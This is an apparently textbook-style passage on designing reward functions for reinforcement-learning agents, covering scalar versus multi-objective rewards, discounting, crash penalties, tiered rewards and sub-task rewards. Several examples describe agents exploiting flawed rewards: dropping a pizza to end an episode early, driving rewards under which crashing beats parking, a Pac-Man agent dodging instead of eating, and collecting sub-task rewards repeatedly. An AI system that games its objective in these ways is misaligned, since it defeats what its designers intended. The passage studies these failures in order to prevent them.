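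Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals are not random sets, so we can't infer from this how often designers will run into the problem. More worrying in practice, a goal may have a suitable reward in each of two kitchens and still have no single reward function that works in both.

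### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that are common in practice, and required the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first. Training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

A *multi-objective* task has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can express the rule only if it amounts to adding up the rewards with fixed weights. Suppose three pizza robots have average quality and speed scores of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. A designer who judges each robot by its worse score prefers the third. But with a weight of *w* on quality and 1 − *w* on speed, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third robot never has the highest total.

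Other sensible rules also can't be expressed as a single scalar reward. One rule puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. Another counts how many targets a robot meets, and a third maximises one reward while keeping another above a threshold. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

In a *risk-sensitive* task, the spread of results matters as well as the average. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a function to each return that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain return then scores 2.24, while the gamble averages only 1.66.

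This attitude to risk usually can't be built into the reward. The first point of reward raises the square root of the total by 1 and the second by only 0.41, so the reward for a step would have to depend on how much the agent had already earned. More generally, Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a new reward ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as the old one, its return is the old return times a positive constant, plus another constant. This leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. There can be exceptions in particular environments, such as those where each situation can arise in only one way and so reveals everything that came before, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to use them.

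A *modal* task depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the robot must always be able to reach the oven's off switch, even if it never needs to press it. In a known kitchen, the designer can list the positions from which the switch is out of reach and penalise them, but the list is wrong once somebody moves a table. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one given environment, but that no ordinary reward can express a genuinely modal task in every environment.

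### The dispute over whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, which is a different and bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. To keep a kitchen as clean as possible, a robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they are, and encourage children to make less mess. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, which became good at openings, tactics and endgames in Go with a reward only for winning.

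The salt and pepper example does not refute this claim, which is about what an agent learns in pursuit of one goal, not whether every goal has a reward. But Silver and colleagues also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk, and they treated methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. The results on risk show that this overstates what a single reward can represent, at least when the reward depends only on the latest step.

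Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They accept that one reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn to imitate. But they object that fixed weights put some good compromises out of reach, as with the balanced pizza robot. They add that an agent that receives only the total has little information to help it adapt when priorities change. If the restaurant decides that speed matters more, a robot that has learned about speed and quality separately can adjust almost at once.

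They also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, and the value of each depends on the animal's condition. That dependence doesn't rule out a single reward, because the reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) concede this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, though they too think that one reward cannot describe an animal's goals.

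The harder case, in their view, is a survival limit. Suppose an animal must get as much food as it can while keeping its average daily risk of being eaten below 1%. If foraging carries a 2% risk and hiding carries none, it should forage on just under half of all days. A single reward can favour foraging, favour hiding or make them equally good, but it cannot make a mixture of the two better than either alone.

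The two sides draw opposite lessons about safety from the same example. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, quarry stone and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips consumes everything else to make them. They argue that separate rewards would let people include safety explicitly, see which trade-off the agent had made, and correct it. This is a good argument for transparency but a weaker one for using several rewards, because a designer can leave safety out of a list of rewards as easily as out of a single total.

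Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the completeness axiom instead, because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. In the kitchen, a single reward fixes how many late pizzas are worth one burnt hand. The designer may reasonably feel that no such number exists, but the robot still has to act, and its actions will imply one. The objection does support choosing that number openly. The paper itself recommends knowing what the axioms demand and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

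The 2026 papers are mostly about what to do in practice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with Vamplew and colleagues but warns that rewards with several components are complex to design. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends the weighted sum as easy to interpret and compute with, and handles complications within the individual terms. For instance, one term could be the lower of each pizza's quality and speed scores. That would favour the balanced robot if its individual pizzas are also balanced, which may be what the designer wanted.

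*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. Other languages for goals are available, so choosing reward is a practical decision. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 formalisms, including temporal logic and reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached. It found none that could express everything the others could and was also straightforward to optimise.

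### What the designer can do

The simplest remedy is to put the missing history into the state. If the state records what is on table 1, the designer can give a reward of 1 for putting the other item on table 2, and both correct arrangements receive the same reward. Adding history also works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can learn to do this only if the state includes the first number. The designer should add only the facts that the goal depends on, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

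More memory does not help when the goal is about averages over many runs, such as breaking plates in at most 2% of them. The designer can instead use a *constraint*, training the robot to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit, which avoids having to decide how many pizzas a plate is worth.

Constraints on averages can have odd effects, however, because they break the independence axiom. Suppose a careful way of cutting breaks a plate in 1% of runs, and a faster way does so in 3%, which is over the limit. If the robot spends half its runs wiping tables, which breaks nothing, the faster way brings the overall average to 1.5%. That is within the limit, so the faster way becomes the better choice. A designer who wants careful cutting every time has to apply the limit to the cutting runs alone.

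The remaining option is to keep the rewards apart and compare them in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) covers the case where a designer gives up the continuity axiom because no amount of good can offset one outcome, such as a fire. Two numbers are then enough to express the goal. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome, and uses the expected reward only to choose between equally safe policies. Optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike optimal policies under constraints. But because safety has absolute priority, the robot will stand still instead of cooking if that is even a billionth safer.

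A more flexible version lets people choose the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues propose training a set of policies for different priorities, letting a person choose one, and reviewing that choice after seeing the results. This takes more computation, and the algorithms are harder to build than those for a single reward, but the restaurant can compare a fast robot with a careful one before deciding how much speed it wants.

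## Setting the sign, size and timing of rewards

A designer who has settled what to reward still has to choose the numbers, and a modest change in one of them can turn a sensible policy into an absurd one. A standard teaching example shows this with a robot on a small grid. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, sets it out as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
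|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | | | |
| Middle row | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Bottom row | | | | exit, +1 |

The robot can move up, down, left or right. It goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips at a right angle to it the other 20%, equally often to each side. If it bumps into a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Entering an exit ends the episode with the reward shown, and entering any other square gives a fixed step reward. There is no discounting.

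### The reward for each step

The exits keep their values of +1 and −1 throughout, but the best policy depends on the step reward:

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Run for the nearest exit. From the start this is the −1 exit, which is four moves away instead of five. |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take a short route to the +1 exit, even if it passes the −1 exit. |
| −0.04 | From the top row, go back to the left and take the long way round. Accept a small risk in the two squares next to the −1 exit. |
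| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, however long this takes. |
| Above 0 | Never leave. |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. Each threshold marks a point where two ways of behaving are equally good. For example, suppose the robot is in the top right corner, directly above the −1 exit. If it tries to go left, it may slip down into the exit. If it pushes against the edge instead, it can't fall, but it has to wait until it slips left, which takes ten moves on average. Going left saves about nine of those moves, but carries a one in nine chance of ending up in the bad exit. With a step reward of −0.0221, the square to the left has a value of about 0.77, so falling into the exit is 1.77 worse than reaching that square. The expected loss from this risk is one ninth of 1.77, or about 0.20, which is also the total penalty for nine moves. If the penalty per step is any smaller,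 the robot should push against the edge.

The difference in value between a safe action and a risky one can be small. In the third square of the top row, with a step reward of −0.04, Gao calculates a value of 0.651 for going left and 0.632 for going down past the bad exit. A robot with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily choose the riskier route.

### Multiplying rewards and adding to them

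Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, a task with exits worth +10 and −10 and a step reward of −0.4 has the same optimal policies as one with exits worth +1 and −1 and a step reward of −0.04.

The size of the rewards may still affect learning a lot. In the earlier pizza robot example, one successful run with a reward of 10 raised the probability of picking up the cutter, rather than waiting, from 50% to about 65%. With a reward of 100 for serving and the same step size, that run would raise it to 99.8%, and the robot would almost never try waiting again, even if the success had been a fluke. With a reward of 1, the probability would rise only to 51.5%, and learning would be slow. Designers therefore often rescale rewards to suit the learning method.

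Clipping, which replaces rewards outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, can change the task. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the learning program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1. A car that crashes on 40% of its trips then has an average return of 0.2 per trip, which is higher than the return of 0 from not driving.

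Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies in an endless task with a fixed discount factor γ below 1, because an extra reward of *c* at each step raises every value by the same amount, *c*/(1 − γ). But if this adds 100 to every value, a difference of 0.5 between two actions may be harder to learn. Some methods for endless tasks subtract the average reward for this reason.

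When episodes can differ in length, adding the same constant changes the goal. Suppose the pizza robot gets an extra 0.2 at every step, without discounting. Serving the pizza at step 8 now has a return of 11.6, but never serving it has a return of 20, because the run then lasts 100 steps. The best policy is to hold the cut pizza until the last step and serve it then, for a return of 30.

Subtracting 0.2 at every step encourages speed, but it also encourages the robot to end the run early. Serving at step 8 has a return of 8.4, and serving at step 60 has a return of −2. If dropping the pizza on the floor also ended the run, the robot could do that at step 2 and get −0.4. This is better than any run that takes more than 52 steps to serve the pizza, so a robot that is still slow at serving might learn to drop the pizza instead. The designer can prevent this by making the penalty for dropping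 the pizza larger than the total of the step penalties it avoids. Here a penalty of 25 would be enough, since even a run that lasts all 100 steps without serving the pizza has a return of −20.

### The discount factor and the planning horizon

The discount factor γ determines how much a distant reward can influence a decision now. A reward shrinks to a tenth of its size after log(0.1)/log(γ) steps. For a self-driving car that acts ten times a second, Knox calculates that this takes 2.2 seconds with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99, and nearly four minutes with γ = 0.999. Even γ = 0.99 leaves only about 0.1% of a reward that is 69 seconds away, so a car trained with it has almost no incentive to change lanes now for an exit two minutes down the road.

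Changing γ can therefore change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. In another of Knox's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of equal length. One gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the other gives a reward of 2 on its second step. The delayed reward is worth 2γ when the agent chooses, so the agent should take the immediate reward if γ is below 0.5 and wait if it is above.

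The horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a time step. If an engineer doubles the number of actions per second and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon halves. To keep it the same, the engineer should replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. The engineer should also roughly halve any reward given at every step, or it will count twice as much relative to rewards given once.

Discounting and a step penalty both encourage the agent to reach rewards quickly, but they treat bad outcomes differently. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that is ten steps away counts as 3.5, so the agent gains by putting it off. A step penalty lowers the return for each step of delay, whether the outcome is good or bad.

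Without discounting or a penalty for each step, a slow success earns as much as a quick one, so the agent has no reason to hurry. A university problem sheet, *Exercises 06*, describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. After a while, it shows no improvement. AlphaZero, which also trained without discounting, didn't hurry to finish its games either. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it on a version of chess that allows players to capture their own pieces. In winning positions, it occasionally captured its own queen for no good reason.

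Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, and using it only inside the learning algorithm, where it can make training more stable. People judging a taxi ride don't give each minute a fixed percentage less weight than the one before. If speed matters, the designer can include time in the reward and give it an explicit weight.

### Finding the trade-off that the numbers imply

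The designer can calculate the exchange rate between outcomes that a set of rewards implies. Suppose a racing drone can fly a riskier line that gains 5 points and adds a 2% chance of a crash. A crash ends the run, so the drone loses the crash penalty *P* and also the 50 points it would have earned afterwards. The risky line is worse on average only if:

0.02 × (*P* + 50) > 5, so *P* > 200

With a crash penalty of 100, the drone would still do better by taking the risk to gain 5 points. A crash loses it 150 points, including forfeited future reward, so the added risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.02 × 150 = 3 points. In general, to deter the risk, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the added risk, minus the future reward that a crash forfeits. Under Swift's racing reward, a crash likewise brought a penalty and forfeited the reward for later progress.

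The designer can also start from the penalty and work out which risks would be worth taking. With *P* = 200, the drone should accept a 2% risk of crashing for any gain above 5 points and a 0.2% risk for any gain above half a point. If cutting one corner gains the drone about half a point, and a crash destroys an expensive drone, the penalty is probably too low.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

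Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of calculation to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

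| Check | Question for the designer | Example or finding from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers did this, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Order of preference | Does the drive that people prefer get the higher return? | In 7 of 9 reward functions, a crash beat staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate is driving as good as staying parked? | None of the 9 required driving more safely than a drunk teenager |
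| Loopholes | Does the agent's bad habit increase its return? | A racing car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | Without a term for comfort, the car may brake and accelerate sharply |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Collision and repair penalties both count damage to the car |
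| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Are the reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions all stated? | Only 1 of 10 papers stated them all |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts just 0.00002 for maximum collision damage. By their estimate, on a one-kilometre trip the crashing car earns 501 points and the parked car earns 0. Crashing loses the points for the second half of the trip, which is still less than the parked car loses by not moving.

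A reward for crossing intersections passed this check. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying put until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash halfway. They then looked for the success rate *p* at which driving and staying put are equally good:

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1, so *p* = 0.835

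Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in six therefore scores the same as a parked car. If the designer would accept at most one crash in a thousand crossings, the same equation gives a collision penalty of about 1,800 instead of 10.

Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, parking and driving score equally when the car crashes once every 1.02 kilometres. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough because they had to assume speeds and distances for many of the papers, one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, and the two rewards that passed the second check were for very short drives in places where collisions are more likely than on an open road. But these problems seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

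Researchers have a practical reason for setting low crash penalties. A car that is just learning to drive crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, the designer first has to decide what that value is.

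Designers must also choose the unit of progress carefully. If reward is proportional to distance, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Most people would prefer the cancellations. One way to find such preferences is to ask what people would pay for each outcome and express every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one in a million risk of death would cost $11.60. This makes the trade-off explicit, although people may still dispute the price.

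### Changing the value of a result in chess

Unlike the driving study, which examined the reward functions without retraining the cars, Tomašev and colleagues changed the value of one outcome in chess and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch. A stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, normally counts as a draw. Under their rule, the player who forces stalemate wins, so the result changes from 0 for both players to +1 for that player and −1 for the other.

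The effect was small. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the later magazine version of the study, reports 2.4% fewer draws than under the usual rules when AlphaZero had one second per move, and 0.8% fewer when it had a minute. In the one-minute games, 31% of wins came by stalemate, but this overstates the new rule's importance because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate.

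Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who studied the games, found that the new rule changed little in the opening and middlegame. It mattered mostly in certain endgames, and the defender could nearly always hold a draw without relying on stalemate. Changing the value of an outcome affects behaviour only where the agent can cause or avoid that outcome, and in these games both players adapted.

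The change still affected positions long before the end of the game. Tomašev and colleagues estimated the value of each piece from how well it predicted the result. Under the usual rules, a rook was worth 5.63 pawns and a queen 9.5, compared with 4.76 and 8.96 when stalemate counted as a win. Pawns probably became more valuable relative to the other pieces because an extra pawn wins some endgames that would otherwise be drawn by stalemate.

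Changing the value of all draws would affect far more games. According to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026), up to about 65–75% of elite games and 95% of games between top engines end in a draw. The paper suggests that players often put safety above winning, and that this explains why draws were notably less common in a recent set of games where a win was worth much more than a draw, as in the 2026 Candidates Tournament. The lower draw rate fits the earlier calculation, in which a lower value for draws made the riskier position better, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because younger and lower-rated players also tend to draw less.

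### Spacing the values of good and bad states

A designer who doesn't know the exact risks in advance can still rule out many bad choices of reward. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues consider tasks with goal states, bad states such as lava, and ordinary background states, where reaching a goal or a bad state ends the episode. Even with lava given the lowest reward and the goal the highest, 90.5% of the 1,000 random sets of rewards they drew for the grid world described above led to a policy that was worse than another available policy. By every time step, the other policy was at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have fallen into the lava, and at some time step it was strictly better.

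Their rule excludes such policies:

lava reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the return from wandering among background states forever, which must be lower than the reward for the goal and higher than the reward for the lava. With γ = 0.9 and a step reward of −0.04, this return is −0.4, so rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava satisfy the rule. With γ = 0.99 it is −4, and the lava would need a reward below −4. A step reward of +0.02 with γ = 0.99 also breaks the rule, because wandering then has a return of 2, which is more than the goal's reward of 1.

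The rule guarantees a good policy even if the designer doesn't know how likely the robot is to slip, but a reward that breaks the rule may still work. If one policy is faster and another is safer, the rule does not determine which to prefer, so the designer still needs to calculate the trade-off the reward implies, as with the drone.

For tasks with intermediate stages, Zhou and colleagues extend the rule to any number of tiers. The best tier has a reward of at most 0, and each lower tier must have a reward more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as the one above it. The agent then does best by moving up the tiers as quickly as it can and not falling back. For the pizza robot with γ = 0.9, the rewards could be 0 for a served pizza, −0.1 per step with a cut pizza, −1.1 with the cutter in hand, −11.1 with the pizza on the board, −111.1 with it just out of the oven, and −1,111.1 with it still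 inside.

Negative rewards also help with exploration. If the agent's estimates all start at 0, every action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. In a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order, it learned faster with tiered rewards than with a reward of −1 per step and +1 at the goal. It also learned faster than with potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in estimated progress, using the same tiers. The results were similar in three navigation tasks where the agent learned from images, although the shaped reward did better at first in one of them.

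The numbers grow quickly, however. With γ = 0.99, the pizza robot's lowest reward would be about −10 million. Deep learning methods usually need rewards in a narrow range, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled theirs to between −1 and 0. In one task, learning slowed steadily as the number of tiers rose above five. They think this is because the upper tiers' rescaled rewards were all within about a millionth of zero, too close together for the learner to distinguish.

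## Deciding whether to reward sub-tasks

The basic pizza robot receives only a *task reward* of 10 for serving a cut pizza, and it may never get that reward by chance. The designer can add *sub-task rewards* for steps on the way, such as taking the pizza out of the oven. These can make a hopeless learning problem manageable, but the robot may learn to collect them without serving the pizza.

### Finding the first reward

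Suppose that in one episode of random behaviour, the robot has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the pizza out of the oven. If it succeeds, it has a 1 in 20 chance of setting the pizza on the board, and so on for all five sub-tasks. It then serves a pizza about once every 20⁵ (3.2 million) episodes. At ten seconds per episode, this is about a year of continuous practice, after which there is still a 37% chance that it has not served a pizza.

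If the robot gets a reward for taking the pizza out of the oven, it first finds that reward after about 20 episodes. Once it can do this every time, it needs about 20 more to find a reward for setting the pizza on the board. If every sub-task has a reward, the robot finds all five in about 100 episodes, plus the practice it needs to make each step reliable. It is only a little slower if the steps are less reliable. If it completes each of the first four sub-tasks 90% of the time, it finds the last reward in about 30 episodes instead of 20.

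The position of a reward also matters. With one extra reward for the third sub-task, picking up the cutter with the pizza on the board, the robot would need about 8,000 episodes to find that reward and then about 400 more to serve the pizza. If the designer rewarded cutting the pizza instead, the robot would need 160,000 episodes to find the extra reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) points out that counting the non-zero rewards does not show where they lie in relation to the sub-tasks.

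The designer can check whether sub-task rewards are needed by running the untrained robot for 1,000 episodes. If it serves a pizza in 10 of them, the task reward may be enough. If it never does, its success rate is probably below 0.3% and could be far lower.

### The argument from chess

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto argue against rewarding sub-tasks. They say designers should reward a chess program for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how.

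For example, suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for each point of material it captures. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a queen 9, and the opponent's pieces 39 in total. A program that captures 30 points of material and then loses has a return of 2.0, while one that takes two pawns and gives checkmate has a return of only 1.2.

With a smaller reward of 0.01 per point, all 39 points together add only 0.39, so any win earns more than any loss. But the program may still put off checkmate to take more pieces. If it can capture another 30 points first, it gains 0.30, so it should accept a risk of up to 30% that the win turns into a draw.

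The designer can also give the agent knowledge about how to do a task without rewarding sub-tasks. The agent can start with a rough estimate of each state's value, such as 4 when the pizza is on the board, or with a policy that already does part of the task. If the estimate is bad, the agent corrects it through experience, but it keeps pursuing a badly chosen reward however long it trains.

### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

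Sutton and Barto's advice works well for AlphaZero, which gets wins and losses from its first games. Other agents may be unable to learn much from the designer's own reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, therefore separate two jobs that a reward usually does at once. The *objective reward* measures how well the agent serves the designer's purpose, and the *internal reward* is what the agent learns from. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the internal reward that leads a given agent to the highest expected objective return:

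best internal reward = the R that maximises E[objective return of the agent when it learns from R]

The objective reward is itself one of the candidates for the internal reward R, so the best candidate is at least as good as the objective reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes the same problem in terms of evolution, with reproductive success in place of the designer's purpose and an animal's built-in rewards in place of R.

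Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested the idea with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. One worm at a time sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and in some positions it has to look eight steps ahead to find the worm. If its limit is shorter, every direction can look equally good, and it then moves at random.

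The internal reward included a bonus of 1 − 1/*c* for each action, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bird earned no bonus for repeating an action immediately, and 0.95 for an action it had last taken 20 steps earlier. For each planning limit, the researchers searched for the best weights on the worms and the bonus. The bonus made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead. For birds between those limits it helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

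In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it was in the same place:

| Bird | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 167 |
| Learns from the objective reward alone | about 116,000 |
| Learns from the best mixture of worms and bonus | 13 |
| Also keeps track of where it has already looked | 9 |

In the best mixture, the bonus had almost seven times the weight of the worms. A designer who cared only about worms would probably not choose those weights, but they led to far more worms than the designer's own reward did.

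This is good evidence that a limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's purpose. It is weaker evidence for sub-task rewards in particular, because the bonus encouraged searching in general. The researchers also found the weights by simulating many birds and counting worms, which would be impractical for most designers of real robots. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that instead adjusts the internal reward while the agent is acting.

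The researchers conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. If so, sub-task rewards should become less useful as learning methods improve. A designer who switches to a better method should therefore test whether the old sub-task rewards still help.

### When sub-task rewards speed up learning

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, proved that sub-task rewards speed up learning under certain conditions. They measured speed in rounds of *value iteration*, which updates every state's value in each round using the values of the states that can follow it. If all values start at 0, the effect of the goal reward spreads back one step per round, so an agent that starts eight steps away needs eight rounds before it can reach the goal by always moving to the state with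 the highest value.

In their example, the agent has to pass two checkpoints on this eight-step route, and no stretch between them is longer than three steps. With a reward at each checkpoint, three rounds are enough, because the agent only has to find its way to the next one. In general, the number of rounds falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch. The proof requires that:

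- the same action in the same state always has the same result;
- the agent can complete each sub-task at most once per episode;
- every route to the goal includes all the sub-tasks, in the same order;
- all the sub-task rewards are positive and equal.

The pizza robot does not fully meet these conditions. Its gripper sometimes slips, and it could put the pizza back in the oven and take it out again, which might let it collect the same reward repeatedly. The designer can prevent repeated rewards by rewarding each sub-task only once per episode and recording in the state which ones the robot has completed.

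If several routes lead to the goal through different sub-tasks, rewarding the sub-tasks can still speed up learning, but the agent may not take the shortest route. For example, a robot that could serve a ready-sliced pizza might cut a whole one instead, because it would collect more sub-task rewards. Agents took such detours in the paper's key-and-door mazes when the final reward was small.

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning gave a reward of 10 and losing gave −10. The agents won the following shares of their games:

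| Added reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per piece of food | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per piece of food | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per piece of food and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The food rewards mainly saved time, since the agent without them eventually won almost as often. The reward for survival had a much more lasting effect, and it was harmful. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. The agent has to eat every piece of food to win, but it can survive for a long time without getting any closer to winning.

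This suggests giving larger rewards for achievements that can happen only once, and very small ones for things the agent can do repeatedly. Zhai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 was rewarded this way. It received 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, but only 0.006 for gaining gold.

### Checkpoints in a soccer game

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) compared rewards with and without sub-tasks on a harder problem. The agent plays a simulated eleven-a-side soccer match of 3,000 steps against a scripted opponent. It controls one player at a time, and a script moves the rest of its team.

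The goals-only reward is +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The checkpoint reward adds credit for moving the ball forward. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and the agent receives 0.1 the first time in a match that its team has the ball in each region, so all ten together are worth as much as one goal. When the team scores, the agent also receives any checkpoint rewards it has not yet collected.

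With this last rule, a team earns 2 whether it scores from the fourth region or takes the ball through all ten regions before scoring. Without it, the goal from the fourth region would earn only 1.4, and the agent would have a reason to pass up good long shots.

The rule also limits how far the checkpoints can distort the result. A team that scores always receives the full 1 for checkpoints, so, leaving discounting aside, the return ranks all matches in which the team scores by goal difference. Some distortion remains when it doesn't score. A goalless draw with all ten checkpoints earns 1, the same as a 1–1 draw, and a 1–0 defeat with all ten earns 0, the same as a goalless draw with none.

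Kurach and colleagues tested three learning methods. PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while DQN learns the value of each action. These are the average goal differences per match against opponents of three strengths:

| Method and training steps | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | Goals only | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| | Checkpoints | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
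| IMPALA, 500 million | Goals only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| | Checkpoints | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| DQN, 500 million | Goals only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| | Checkpoints | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

The comparison is fairly strong evidence. The researchers tuned each method separately for each reward and averaged five training runs. They also measured performance in goals, so the checkpoint rewards could not inflate the scores. With checkpoint rewards, PPO and IMPALA improved against every opponent, and IMPALA went from losing to winning against the hard one. DQN gained much less and did slightly worse against the easy opponent, so how much a sub-task reward helps depends on the learning method as well as the task.

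The benefit also took time to appear. After 20 million steps, IMPALA lost to the easy opponent by an average of 1.00 goals with checkpoints and 0.01 without them. A designer who stopped there would have concluded that the checkpoints did harm. In short practice drills, such as running towards an empty goal, the choice of reward made little difference.

Researchers still use this design. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a single attack that lasts up to 200 steps and ends early if the player loses the ball. The checkpoints matter more here than in a full match, because a player who crosses all ten regions and then loses the ball still earns 1 out of a possible 2.

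### The work of writing sub-task rewards

The soccer checkpoints needed little more than a measurement of distance. Rewards for handling objects can take much more work. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) gives the example of a simulated robot that has to open a cabinet door. The hand-written reward for this task has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 parameters to tune. It measures, among other things, the distance from the hand to the handle, the angle of the grip and the speed of the door. Its designers reported spending over a month on it.

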